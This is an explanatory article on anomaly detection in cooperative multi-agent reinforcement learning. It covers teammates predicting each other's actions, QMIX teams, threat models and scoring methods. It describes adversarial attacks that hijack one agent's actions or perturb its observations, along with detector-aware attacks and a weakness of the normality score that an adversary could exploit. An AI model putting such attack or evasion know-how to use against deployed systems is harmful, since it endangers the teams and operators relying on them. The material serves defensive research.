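# Anomaly scores from predicted teammate actions in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning

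## Cooperative teams, compromised members and what the detector must decide

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error to maximise a shared reward. Engineers study it for drone swarms, automated driving, 5G networks and power grid control. The team depends on every member doing its part, and an attacker who takes over one member can turn it against the rest. Anomaly scores from predicted teammate actions are a way to detect this while the team is operating. Each agent learns to predict its teammates' next actions from its own observations, and it flags a teammate whose actions are repeatedly improbable under those predictions.

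The method comes mainly from Kazari, Shereen and Dán at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm. Their *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) presents a detector for agents that choose from a finite list of actions. Lischke and colleagues had published their own detector for such agents a year earlier. *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by the same three KTH researchers, extends the idea to continuous actions such as motor forces. Here, the observer is the agent that runs the detector, and the target is the teammate whose actions it checks. A victim is an agent whose actions or observations an adversary has taken over. The detector must decide whether the target is a victim.

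### The decision process

Both papers model the team's task as a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. "Markov" means that the next state of the world depends only on the present state and the present actions. The other two adjectives mean that no agent observes the whole state and that each acts on its own information. In the notation of the 2023 paper, the process is a tuple

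$$M = (\mathcal{N}, S, \{A^i\}, R, P, \{O^i\}, \gamma),$$

where $\mathcal{N} = \{1, \dots, N\}$ is the set of agents, $S$ the set of states, $A^i$ the actions open to agent $i$ and $O^i$ the observations it can receive. At time step $t$, agent $i$ receives an observation $o^i_t$ and takes an action $a^i_t$. The actions of all agents together, $\mathbf{a}_t$, move the world from state $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ with probability $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)$, and every agent receives the same reward $R_t = R(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)$. The agents start without knowing $P$ or $R$. Their aim is to make the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^{t-1} R_t$ as large as possible, where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

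An agent's local history is everything it has observed and done so far in the episode, $\tau^i_t = (o^i_1, a^i_1, \dots, o^i_t)$. Its policy $\pi^i$ maps that history to an action. Because all agents share the same reward, a sudden fall in reward does not show which agent caused it.

### Training together, acting apart

An agent in the field often cannot access its teammates' observations, but designers can lift that restriction during training in a simulator or laboratory. Centralized training with decentralized execution takes advantage of this. The learning algorithm uses every agent's local history and the full state, but each trained policy uses only its own agent's local history.

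The standard example is QMIX, which Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe in full. Each agent has a recurrent neural network that takes in its latest observation and its last action and outputs a value $Q_i$ for every action it could take next. A second network, the mixing network, combines the values of the chosen actions into $Q_{tot}$, an estimate of the team's future reward. Training adjusts all the networks together so that $Q_{tot}$ comes closer to the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next step. The design imposes one constraint:

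$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i} \geq 0 \quad \text{for every agent } i.$$

Raising one agent's value can therefore never lower the team's, so the best joint action is the one in which each agent takes its own highest-valued action. On a StarCraft map with five agents and eleven actions each, a search over joint actions would have to compare 161,051 combinations, whereas each agent in a QMIX team compares eleven values. Engineers can discard the mixing network after training.

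The constraint limits which payoffs the mixing network can represent. Suppose two agents earn 8 if both choose B, 2 if both choose A, and 1 if they differ. Each agent's better action then depends on what the other chooses at the same moment, and no mixing network that obeys the constraint can reproduce those payoffs. For anomaly detection, it matters more that the mixing network is gone after deployment. Nothing in the running team then estimates how the team as a whole is doing, and each agent keeps acting on its own history, whatever has happened to its neighbour.

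### What one compromised agent can do

Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) tested this in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, which they describe as the first study of such teams under attack. They trained a QMIX team of five StarCraft units, two Stalkers and three Zealots, to fight an identical army controlled by the game. The adversary targeted one Stalker and could influence it only by altering the 96 numbers, each between −1 and 1, that made up the unit's observation.

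The obvious ways of choosing a harmful action rely on the mixing network, which predicts the team's reward badly once an agent misbehaves because it learned from agents that always choose their best actions. Lin and colleagues therefore first froze the other four policies, making those agents part of the victim's environment, and used ordinary single-agent reinforcement learning to find a hostile policy for the victim that minimised the team reward. Then, at each time step, they searched for a small change to the victim Stalker's observation that would make its own network select the hostile policy's action. The search altered two features at a time and took larger steps if small ones failed.

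When the hostile policy controlled the Stalker directly, it cut the average team reward over 500 games from 20.00 to 9.39 and the win rate from 99.80% to zero. (The abstract gives the starting win rate as 98.9%.) Altering only the observations did just as much damage, and the total change across the 96 features averaged 8.33. The victim left its team at the start of the battle and hid until the others were nearly dead. It then moved towards the enemy and was usually backing away again when it died.

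In one comparison run, a Stalker that acted at random was enough to bring the win rate down to 3.40%. In an even battle of five against five, much of the harm probably comes from losing a useful fifth fighter, and the clever policy adds only the rest.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, ran a similar experiment with a "traitor" whose actions they controlled directly. On the same map, the win rate of a QMIX team fell from 96.88% to zero, and that of a team trained with MAPPO, a different algorithm, fell from 100% to zero. They played only 32 episodes per condition, and zero wins in 32 is compatible with a true win rate as high as 9%, but the direction of the effect is hardly in doubt. The effect was also large in a bigger team. With eleven Marines a side, a single traitor reduced the QMIX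 team's wins from 32 to two. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applied a newer observation attack to the single Stalker, which again cut both reward and win rate, averaged over ten random seeds.

Results vary more outside StarCraft. In Pistonball, a game in which ten pistons push a ball along, Kazari and colleagues recorded an average reward of 228.6 without an attack. The average fell only to 202.1 when one piston moved at random, but to 83.1 when a trained adversary controlled one.

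### The threat model

The two detection papers assume an adversary that takes control of one victim, $v$, after training. At each step, the adversary receives its own observation and replaces the victim's action $a^v_t$ with another, $a^{adv}_t$. In the 2023 paper, the adversary may know more or less than the victim; in the 2025 paper, it receives exactly the victim's observations. This model excludes tampering during training, which Guo and colleagues also studied by flipping the sign of some rewards. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (2026) uses a stronger adversary, a hidden coalition that sees the team's planned joint action before replacing its own members' actions.

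Tests of the detectors use four basic attacks:

- **Action attack:** the adversary trains a policy that chooses the victim's actions so as to minimise the team reward.
- **Observation attack:** the adversary falsifies what the victim observes, and the victim's own policy then picks the harmful action.
- **Random actions:** at every step the adversary draws the victim's action uniformly from all those in $A^v$.
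- **Gradient-based attack:** the adversary nudges each continuous action in the direction that lowers its estimated value, $a^{adv}_t = \mathrm{Proj}\{a^v_t - \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_a Q^v(\tau^v_t, a^v_t))\}$, where $\epsilon$ sets the size of the nudge and Proj returns the result to the permitted range.

Both papers add detector-aware attacks, whose policies learn to keep the score looking normal.

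Teammates cannot tell these attacks apart because they see neither the victim's observations nor the workings of its network. An adversary might falsify the Stalker's observations or overwrite its orders, but in both cases the other four units see the Stalker walk away from a fight. Kazari and colleagues use this to justify treating every attack as a replacement of actions, which lets one detector cover them all. For the same reason, the detector cannot be used to determine how an attack was carried out, or to distinguish an attack from a broken motor.

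### The detection problem

For an observer $i$ and a target $j$, the task is to find a function

$$M^{ij} : (O^i \times A^j)^* \to \{0, 1\}.$$

The star stands for sequences of any length. At time $t$ the function takes the observer's observations paired with the target's actions, $o^i_1, a^j_1, o^i_2, a^j_2, \dots, o^i_t, a^j_t$, and returns 0 for "normal" or 1 for "abnormal". The 2025 paper defines a sequence as normal if it results from agent $j$ following its trained policy $\pi^j$, and abnormal if $j$ is a victim. In that paper, the attack can begin at an unknown time $t_0$, and the observer must identify the victim as soon as possible afterwards.

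"Normal" here describes what the trained policy usually does, whether or not the action helped the team. The definition also assumes that the observer knows what the target did. The 2025 paper states this assumption by defining an "observable neighbour" as an agent whose actions the observer can read directly or infer, for instance from successive positions. The set of observable neighbours stays fixed over time. These conditions are harder to meet in StarCraft, where a unit receives the last actions only of allies within its field of view and cannot tell a distant teammate from a dead one (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019, *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge*). In Lin and colleagues' experiment, the victim spent most of the battle in hiding, so its teammates may often have been unable to see its actions.

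Lin and colleagues had already suggested a possible defence in which agents could estimate one another's action values or reward functions to identify malicious agents. The other main defence is robust training, which exposes the team to a known kind of attack while it learns. Kazari and colleagues accept that this reduces the damage somewhat, but point out that the team remains unaware that anything is wrong. If an alarm identifies the compromised agent, the operators can remove or replace it, or the remaining agents can switch to a policy that does not rely on it.

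An alarm's usefulness depends on the response to it. Lin and colleagues also tried a victim that always took the action its own network valued least. It walked out of sight and stayed there, and its team won 1% of its games. Removing a Stalker from a team of five would leave the other four in much the same position, so on that map the team would also need a replacement or a new plan. The experiments in the two detection papers don't test any response to an alarm.

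### The test environments

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge uses small battles from the strategy game StarCraft II. A separate learning agent controls each unit on one side, and the game's scripted AI controls the enemy. Each unit can see to a distance of nine and shoot to a distance of six, and it observes the position, health, shield and type of every unit in view. *SMACv2* (2022), a successor benchmark, notes that the units have no explicit communication channel at test time. The usual reward counts damage dealt and enemies killed, with a bonus for victory. A battle that runs out of time counts as a defeat.

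The particle environments are simpler: discs moving about a plane. The remaining three are a grid game and two physics simulations.

| Testbed | Trained team | Task | Action of each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft 3m | 3 Marines | Defeat an identical army | One of 9 |
| StarCraft 2s3z | 2 Stalkers, 3 Zealots | Defeat an identical army | One of 11 |
| StarCraft MMM | 7 Marines, 2 Marauders, 1 Medivac (a healer) | Defeat an identical army | One of 16 |
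| Tag | 3 predators | Hit a fleeing prey as often as possible | One of 5, or 5 continuous values |
| World Comm | 4 pursuers, one of them a leader that sees everyone | Stay close to an agent that gathers food and can hide in forests | 5 continuous values (9 for the leader) |
| Cooperative navigation | Usually 3 agents | Cover all landmarks without colliding | A movement in the plane |
| Level-Based Foraging | 5 agents | Collect 4 food items on an 8-by-8 grid, some of which need several agents at once | A step or an attempt to load |
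| Multiwalker | 5 two-legged robots | Carry a package to the right without dropping it | 4 continuous values |
| Pistonball | 10 pistons | Move a ball from right to left | 1 value between −1 and 1 |

The 2023 detector was tested on 2s3z, MMM, Tag and Level-Based Foraging, and the 2025 detector on Multiwalker, Tag, World Comm and Pistonball. Some differences between these environments directly affect detection. An episode of Tag or World Comm lasts 25 steps, compared with up to 150 in MMM and 200 in Multiwalker, so the observer has far less time to gather evidence. Multiwalker's sensors are noisy. In Pistonball, each agent receives a colour image of its surroundings, and the only other agents it can observe are the pistons next to it.

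### Counting hits and false alarms

Both papers evaluate a detector on whole episodes. An episode counts as flagged if any observer raises an alarm at any step. The true positive rate is the share of attacked episodes that are flagged, and the false positive rate is the share of episodes without an attack that are flagged. These rates count late and early alarms equally, so the papers report the time to detection separately.

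Both rates depend on the threshold, the level of suspicion at which the observer flags the target. Suppose a detector scores each episode by the highest level of suspicion reached during it. Four attacked episodes score 9, 7, 6 and 3, and four clean ones score 5, 4, 2 and 1. With the threshold at 5.5, the detector catches three of the four attacks and raises no false alarms, so the true positive rate is 0.75 and the false positive rate is 0. Lowering the threshold to 2.5 catches the fourth attack but also flags two clean episodes, which raises the rates to 1 and 0.5.

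The AUC is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attacked episode has a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen clean one. In the example, the attacked episode scores higher in fourteen of the sixteen possible pairs, so the AUC is 14/16, or 0.875. The two exceptions pair the attack at 3 with the clean episodes at 5 and 4. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Because the AUC averages over all thresholds, including ones with too many false alarms for any operator to choose, two detectors with the same AUC can perform considerably differently at the thresholds an operator would use.

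In the 2025 paper, Kazari and colleagues tested a detector that ignored the target's actions. Each agent looked for anomalies only in its own observations, on the theory that a misbehaving teammate would disturb them. The AUCs were low, at 0.61 in Multiwalker and 0.55 in Tag against the action attack, and 0.5 in both against random actions. The method was adapted from a single-agent detector designed for discrete actions, so a purpose-built one might do better.

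## Training a predictor of a teammate's next action

An observer that judges a target by its actions needs a forecast of what the target would do if nothing were wrong. In both detectors by Kazari and colleagues, the forecast comes from a neural network, the predictor, which takes in the observer's local history and returns a probability distribution over the target's next action. The 2023 paper writes this as

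$$\phi^{ij}(\tau^i_t) = p^{ij}_t,$$

where $i$ is the observer, $j$ is the target, and $p^{ij}_t(a)$ is the probability that the predictor gives to action $a$ at time $t$. The forecast uses everything the observer has observed up to and including step $t$. The observer then compares it with the action the target takes at that step.

### From clean episodes to a trained network

Training starts once the team has learned its task. The engineers freeze every agent's policy and run the team through many episodes without an attack. At each step they record the observer's local history and the target's action, which a simulator can supply. The network learns to predict the recorded action from the history.

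Training the predictor is ordinary supervised classification, with one class for each possible action. The data need no labels for good or bad behaviour and contain no attacks, so the predictor is not tied to any particular kind of attack. However, it was also not trained on the situations an attack creates. Once a victim's actions have disrupted its team, the observer's own history may look unlike anything in the training data, and the predictions may become less reliable.

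The history grows longer at every step, so the network needs a way to summarise it. Kazari and colleagues use a gated recurrent unit, or GRU, which keeps a fixed-length list of numbers called the hidden state. At each step the GRU computes a candidate state $\tilde{h}_t$ from the newest input and the old state, and blends it with the old state:

$$h_t = u_t \odot h_{t-1} + (1 - u_t) \odot \tilde{h}_t.$$

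The gate $u_t$ holds a value between 0 and 1 for each number in the state, and $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. Where the gate is near 1, the network keeps what it had, so an enemy that the observer saw ten steps ago can still affect the forecast. A final layer turns the hidden state into one number $x_a$ per action, and the softmax function converts these into probabilities:

$$p^{ij}_t(a) = \frac{e^{x_a}}{\sum_b e^{x_b}}.$$

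The usual loss for such a classifier is the cross-entropy, $-\log p^{ij}_t(a^j_t)$, averaged over the recorded steps. The loss at a single step is 0.22 if the network gave the target's action a probability of 0.8, and 3.0 if it gave a probability of 0.05. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss.

In the 2023 experiments, Kazari and colleagues trained the predictors for 20,000 episodes. The hidden state had 64 numbers in the StarCraft battle 2s3z and 128 in the other environments. The number of outputs depends on the task. Samvelyan and colleagues list between 7 and 70 actions for the StarCraft scenarios. An episode of Tag lasts 25 steps, so 20,000 episodes provide half a million examples for each pair of observer and target. A simulator can generate that much data easily, but collecting it from real robots would require recording them for a long time without attacks.

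The 2023 paper's abstract describes a network "trained during cooperative learning", but its main text says to train the predictors after the team, so that the policies can be treated as fixed. The experiments follow the main text, so the abstract is probably just loosely worded, but a detector built as it describes would be worse. Suppose a Stalker attacks the nearest enemy in 40% of cases early in its training and always does so by the end. A predictor fitted equally to both periods would put the probability at 70%. The other 30% would go to behaviour that the finished policy never shows, so a victim that behaved like a half-trained agent would look fairly normal. Agents also take random actions during training to explore, which would spread the predicted probabilities further.

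Other work on modelling teammates has a similar restriction. In *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht (2020) trained an agent to model others from its own observations. The agent's policy and its model of the others improved together, but the others' policies stayed fixed. The researchers left the case where several teammates learn at once for future work. Freezing the whole team's policies is safest for a detector, because what an observer's history reveals about the target also depends on how the observer and the remaining agents behave. The same problem returns if policies change after training.

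### What the observer can know

The target acts on its own local history, $\tau^j$, which the observer does not have. An ideal predictor can only average over the histories that the target might have had, given the observer's own:

$$p^{ij}_t(a) = \sum_{\tau^j} P(\tau^j \mid \tau^i_t)\, \pi^j(a \mid \tau^j).$$

Here $\pi^j(a \mid \tau^j)$ is the probability that the target's policy takes action $a$ after history $\tau^j$. For a deterministic policy it is always 0 or 1.

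Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, proved a result of this form for a student network that learns to imitate a teacher with more information. If the student is flexible enough, cross-entropy training teaches it the average of the teacher's policy over all the situations that look alike to the student. If $q(a)$ is the teacher's average probability of action $a$ across one such group of situations, the student's expected loss there is $-\sum_a q(a) \log p(a)$, which is smallest when the student's distribution $p$ equals $q$.

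The average can be far from the teacher's behaviour. In one of their examples, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor, and its goal is equally likely to be at either end. The teacher knows which end it is and walks straight there. A student that sees only a few cells around it learns to step left or right with probability 0.5 each until it is close enough to see an end.

If the teacher is now the target and an observer in the corridor can see neither end, the predictor gives left and right a probability of 0.5 each at the first step, even though the target acts deterministically. If an adversary sent the target the wrong way at this step, that action would be as probable under the predictor as the correct one. If the observer sees the target step left, its history now contains evidence about the goal, and a well-trained predictor gives left a probability close to 1 at the second step.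 If the observer cannot see the target, the forecast stays at 0.5. If the observer had a sensor that identified the correct end 80% of the time, the first forecast would be 0.8 to 0.2, and a healthy target would take the less probable action in one episode out of five.

Weihs and colleagues treat this averaging as a failure because a student that copies the average may act badly. Another of their examples has four doors: one hides a prize of 2, two hide a penalty of 2, and the fourth gives a reward of 1 to anyone who has learned its code. The teacher knows where the prize is but the student doesn't, so a student that imitates the teacher picks at random among the three unlocked doors. It earns −2/3 on average, when it could have earned 1 by learning the code. A detector doesn't have to act on its forecast, so the average is the right forecast for it. However, averaging makes the forecast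 less sharp, leaving many actions, including harmful ones, plausible.

Albrecht and Stone's survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) found relatively little work on predicting behaviour from partial information, most of it about games such as poker. It also noted that existing methods often relied on prior knowledge of how likely each observation was. Three years later, Papoudakis and colleagues built a system that doesn't need this knowledge. A recurrent network turns an agent's observations and past actions into a compact summary, and a second network uses the summary to reconstruct what the other agent observed and did. After training, the agent discards the second network and uses the summary to choose its own actions.

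Papoudakis and colleagues first tested their model on a task in which two agents must each reach the landmark of their own colour but can see only the other's colour, so each must tell the other where to go. After ten steps, the model predicted the other agent's action with more than 90% accuracy. Accuracy at step 20 was lower in a foraging game and a predator-prey game, which they attributed to the other agents being out of view some of the time. The tasks also differ in other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of visibility. In one respect, their prediction task was harder than a detector's, because the other agents could be following any of ten policies, while a predictor for a trained team deals with one known policy per target.

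The 2023 detector's forecasts vary similarly in sharpness. Kazari and colleagues report that in StarCraft the predictor gives some of the target's actions a very low probability, while in the first few steps of Tag it gives all five actions almost equal probability. They suggest that weakly related observations may explain a poor result in Level-Based Foraging, but they also offer a second possible cause.

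In StarCraft, the gap can arise even when the observer is near the target. If they are four apart, an enemy on the target's far side can be eight from the target, within its sight range of nine, but twelve from the observer. The target then turns to deal with an enemy that the observer cannot see.

### Reading the target's actions

A precise prediction is useful only if the observer can find out which action the target took. During training, the simulator records that action. In operation, the target must be an observable neighbour of the observer, and Kazari and colleagues add in the 2025 paper that every agent must have at least one teammate that can observe it. Otherwise, no detector would be checking that agent.

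An observer that has to infer actions from positions, as a drone or an automated car might, learns them after a short delay because it can only measure a movement once it has happened. It may also lose information. In Tag, each predator observes the others' velocities and relative positions, but a velocity in the plane has two components, while an action in the continuous version has five. Many different actions can produce the same movement, so an observer can't recover all five values from movement alone, and a detector that scores the full action needs more direct access to it.

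The target's actions are also evidence for the next forecast, as in the corridor. Papoudakis and colleagues acknowledge that this limits their own method, because when the other agent's actions do not affect what the observer sees, the model learns only an average over everything that agent might be doing.

### Predicting continuous actions

A softmax needs a finite list of actions, but a motor force can take any value in a range. The simplest fix is quantization, which divides the range of each action dimension into intervals and treats every combination of intervals as a class. With $Q$ intervals per dimension and $d$ dimensions, there are $Q^d$ classes. Even three intervals per dimension require many outputs when an action has many dimensions, and they are also coarse. On a scale from −1 to 1, a push of 0.4 and a push of 1 fall into the same interval. Ten intervals per dimension would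 keep more detail but require 100,000 outputs in Tag.

The 2025 detector avoids this by predicting a multivariate normal, or Gaussian, distribution. The network outputs a mean $\mu$, which is the most likely action, and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how far each dimension tends to stray from its mean and which dimensions stray together. Both depend on the observer's local history. The predicted density at an action $a$ is

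$$g(a; \mu, \Sigma) = (2\pi)^{-d/2} \det(\Sigma)^{-1/2} \exp\left[-\tfrac{1}{2}(a-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (a-\mu)\right].$$

The mean has $d$ entries and the symmetric covariance matrix has $d(d+1)/2$ distinct entries, so the total grows with the square of the number of dimensions, while the number of classes under quantization grows exponentially.

| Target | Action dimensions | Gaussian outputs | Three-level quantization outputs |
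|---|---|---|---|
| Pistonball piston | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Multiwalker robot | 4 | 14 | 81 |
| Tag predator | 5 | 20 | 243 |
| World Comm leader | 9 | 54 | 19,683 |

Kazari and colleagues add that a network with thousands of outputs needs much larger hidden layers, so the difference in computation is larger than the extra outputs alone would make it. Quantizing a piston's actions adds almost no computation.

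Training maximises the average log-likelihood of the actions that the target took in clean episodes. This is the same principle as the cross-entropy, with a density in place of a probability. After dropping constants, the network has to minimise the average of

$$\log \det \Sigma + (a-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (a-\mu).$$

The second term is large when the action falls far from the predicted mean relative to the predicted spread. The first term grows with the spread, which stops the network from shrinking the second term by always predicting an enormous spread. In one dimension the expression is $\log \sigma^2 + (a-\mu)^2/\sigma^2$, and the best variance $\sigma^2$ is the average squared error of the predicted mean. The network therefore learns to predict a larger spread in situations where its errors are usually large.

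A covariance matrix must be symmetric and positive definite, which means that it assigns a positive variance to every direction. The raw outputs of a neural network would often break this rule. Kazari and colleagues therefore have the network output a lower triangular matrix $L$, the Cholesky factor, and compute $\Sigma = LL^\top$, which is valid whenever the diagonal entries of $L$ are positive. The paper describes the entries of $L$ as unconstrained, but the loss contains the logarithms of the diagonal ones, so an implementation has to keep those above zero, for instance by taking exponentials. The loss becomes

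$$2 \sum_{k=1}^{d} \log L_{kk} + y^\top y, \qquad \text{where } Ly = a - \mu.$$

Because $L$ is triangular, the computer can solve for $y$ one entry at a time and never has to invert a matrix. Take a target with two joints and

$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma = LL^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each joint has a variance of 1, and the covariance of 0.8 means they usually move together. If both joints exceed their means by 1, then $y_1 = 1$ and $y_2 = (1 - 0.8)/0.6 = 1/3$, so $y^\top y$ is about 1.1. If the first joint is 1 above its mean and the second 1 below, then $y_2 = (-1 - 0.8)/0.6 = -3$ and $y^\top y = 10$. Each joint is equally far from its mean in both cases, but the second combination is far less likely.

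The rest of the design resembles the 2023 predictor. A small layer processes the raw observation before a recurrent network with 128 hidden units, or 256 in Pistonball, summarises the history. For Pistonball's images, the input part reuses the first layers of the agents' policy networks. Training took 5,000 episodes in Multiwalker and Pistonball and 20,000 in Tag and World Comm. Observers whose observations have the same form can share one predictor for each target.

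### Which distribution to predict

Most of the network's outputs specify the full covariance matrix, so Kazari and colleagues tested whether the detector needs it. They tried a Gaussian with a diagonal covariance matrix, which treats the action dimensions as independent and needs only $2d$ outputs. They also tried the Beta distribution, which describes a value between fixed limits, and the Dirichlet distribution, which describes a set of positive values with a fixed sum. The attack replaced the victim's actions with random ones. They left Pistonball out of the comparison because its actions have a single dimension.

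| Predicted distribution | Evidence combined by | Multiwalker AUC | Tag AUC | World Comm AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, full covariance | CUSUM | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| Gaussian, diagonal covariance | CUSUM | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Gaussian, full covariance | Window average | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Beta | Window average | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Dirichlet | Window average | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

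The two Gaussian detectors that use CUSUM, a cumulative sum test, differ only in the covariance matrix. Without the off-diagonal entries, detection fell almost to chance in Tag and World Comm. Kazari and colleagues attribute this to the strong correlation between the dimensions of a healthy agent's action. In the two-joint example, knowing the first joint's movement reduces the variance of the second from 1 to 0.36, but a diagonal Gaussian ignores the correlation and keeps the variance at 1. It gives $y^\top y = 2$ whether the joints move together or in opposite directions. Random actions lack this correlation, which is often the best clue that something is wrong, but the diagonal version cannot detect its absence.

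The results for Beta and Dirichlet are harder to interpret because their scores lack the constant mean that CUSUM relies on, so Kazari and colleagues averaged them over a window of recent steps instead. An appendix gives a fairer comparison by also reporting the full Gaussian with window averaging. The Gaussian still has a clear lead in Tag, at 0.80 against 0.50, but in World Comm it is only slightly better than chance. In Multiwalker, dropping CUSUM hurt the full Gaussian more than dropping the covariances did.

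The comparison of families covers only random actions. A trained adversary might keep the victim's joints coordinated while steering it somewhere harmful, which would make the off-diagonal entries less useful. Where the action dimensions are close to independent, Kazari and colleagues recommend the diagonal version to save computation.

### When one Gaussian is not enough

A Gaussian has a single peak, so it fits poorly when the target has several distinct likely actions. In a version of the corridor example where the target's action is a continuous velocity, the target moves left (−1) or right (1) at the first step, each with probability 0.5. The best-fitting Gaussian has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so it peaks at standing still, which a healthy target never does. An adversary that froze the target would match the forecast perfectly, while each healthy action would have only 61% of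 the peak density.

Kazari and colleagues base their case for the Gaussian on the fact that many learning algorithms for continuous control already use Gaussian policies. If the target's observation, given the observer's, is Gaussian as well, and the target's mean action is a linear function of its observation, then the action looks Gaussian to the observer. They acknowledge that this argument fails if the target might be in one of several quite different situations. They add that the observer in such an environment knows little about what the target sees, which would hinder any distributed detector. A central detector might then be necessary, they say.

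A categorical predictor with the classes left, still and right would assign probabilities of 0.5, 0 and 0.5 in the corridor, so it would give a frozen target a very high anomaly score. A distribution with a single peak discards this useful information. This may partly explain why the quantized detector did slightly better than the Gaussian one against random actions, with an AUC of 0.893 against 0.843 in Tag and 0.713 against 0.677 in World Comm. The two detectors also combine evidence over time differently, so the shape of the distribution is only one possible explanation.

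To check the fit, Kazari and colleagues compared the average score in clean episodes with $-d/2$, the value a Gaussian implies. The two were close in all four environments, for example −2.010 against −2 in Multiwalker and −4.441 against −4.5 in World Comm. This agreement shows that the predicted spread is about the right size overall, but a forecast with its peak in the wrong place can also produce it. In the corridor, both healthy actions score exactly −0.5, the Gaussian value for one dimension, although the true distribution has two peaks and nothing between them. The agreement follows from the training itself. Let $m$ be the average of $(a-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu)$, and multiply the predicted covariance by a factor $c$. The average loss becomes $d \log c + m/c$ plus a constant, which is smallest at $c = m/d$. If the network has already found the best scale, this minimum is at $c =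 1$, so $m = d$ whatever the shape of the true distribution.

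## Turning predicted probabilities into a score

At each step, the observer compares its predicted distribution with the action the target then took and computes an anomaly score, a number that indicates how unexpected the action was. The simplest candidate is the log probability that the predictor gave the action, $\log p^{ij}_t(a^j_t)$. This is the training loss with its sign reversed, so it needs no new calculation, and the observer can sum it over many steps.

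### The fault in the raw log-probability

The log-probability is low when the target does something odd, but it is also low when the predictor had little idea what to expect. Take a target with five actions and two forecasts that the observer might make at different moments:

- **Sharp forecast:** 0.90, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01
- **Flat forecast:** 0.24, 0.20, 0.20, 0.18, 0.18

A healthy target takes each action $a$ with its forecast probability $p(a)$, so its average log-probability is $\sum_a p(a) \log p(a)$. This equals $-H(p)$, where the entropy $H(p)$ measures the forecast's uncertainty. With natural logarithms, the average is −0.45 under the sharp forecast and −1.60 under the flat one. Under the flat forecast, even the most likely action has a log-probability of only −1.43.

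Suppose a victim spends an episode in situations with sharp forecasts. It behaves normally in two steps out of three and picks a random action in the third. Its average log-probability is −1.33, which is higher than that of a healthy teammate who spends the episode in situations with flat forecasts. Any threshold on the average that catches the victim therefore also flags the healthy teammate.

An event is surprising when its probability is small compared with the probabilities of the alternatives. Bunescu and Uduehi (2022), in *Distribution-Based Measures of Surprise for Creative Language*, trace this point to a 1948 essay by Warren Weaver. A shuffled pack can produce more than 635 billion different bridge hands, all equally likely, so any hand a player receives was extremely improbable. Yet nobody finds an ordinary hand surprising, because every other hand was just as improbable.

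Researchers who use probability models to detect unfamiliar images have met a related problem. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) explains it with a standard identity. If a target's actual behaviour is $q$ and the forecast is $p$, the average log-probability is

$$\sum_a q(a) \log p(a) = -D_{KL}(q \,\|\, p) - H(q).$$

A detector needs to measure how far the behaviour departs from the forecast, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$. The entropy $H(q)$ measures only how varied the behaviour is, so abnormal inputs with little variety can score better than normal ones. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, describe a well-known case in which a model trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles gives higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers. The AUC can then fall below 0.1, far worse than guessing.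 When Kim and Yoon raised the entropy of the house-number pictures by adding random noise, the AUC climbed quickly towards 1.

The same thing can happen with actions. Under the flat forecast, a victim that always took the most likely action would average −1.43, better than the healthy average of −1.60.

### Dividing by the likeliest action

Kazari and colleagues replace the raw log-probability with a normality score, which compares the action taken with the likeliest one:

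$$z^{ij}_t = \log \frac{p^{ij}_t(a^j_t)}{\max_a p^{ij}_t(a)}.$$

The score is 0 if the target takes the most likely action and negative otherwise. They say the division accounts for the predictor's confidence.

| Forecast | Probability of the action taken | Log-probability | Normality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 0.90 | −0.11 | 0 |
| Sharp | 0.02 | −3.91 | −3.81 |
| Flat | 0.24 | −1.43 | 0 |
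| Flat | 0.18 | −1.71 | −0.29 |
| Uniform | 0.20 | −1.61 | 0 |

A score of −3.81 means the action was 1/45 as probable as the most likely one, while a score of −0.29 means it was three-quarters as probable, which is no cause for concern.

Dividing by the maximum probability subtracts the same amount from the log-probability of every action at a given step, so the gaps between actions stay the same and only the comparison between steps changes. In the earlier example, the part-time victim now averages −1.22 and the healthy but unpredictable teammate −0.18, so a threshold of −0.7 separates them. However, the division doesn't help detect the victim that always takes the most likely action, because it scores 0 at every step, which is still better than a healthy target.

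When the predicted distribution is uniform, every action scores 0, so the score carries no information. Kazari and colleagues found scores around 0 in the first few steps of Tag, where predictions are nearly uniform, whether or not an attack was under way. An average near 0 can therefore mean either that the target took the actions that were confidently predicted or that the predictions were close to uniform. An adversary may exploit the second possibility.

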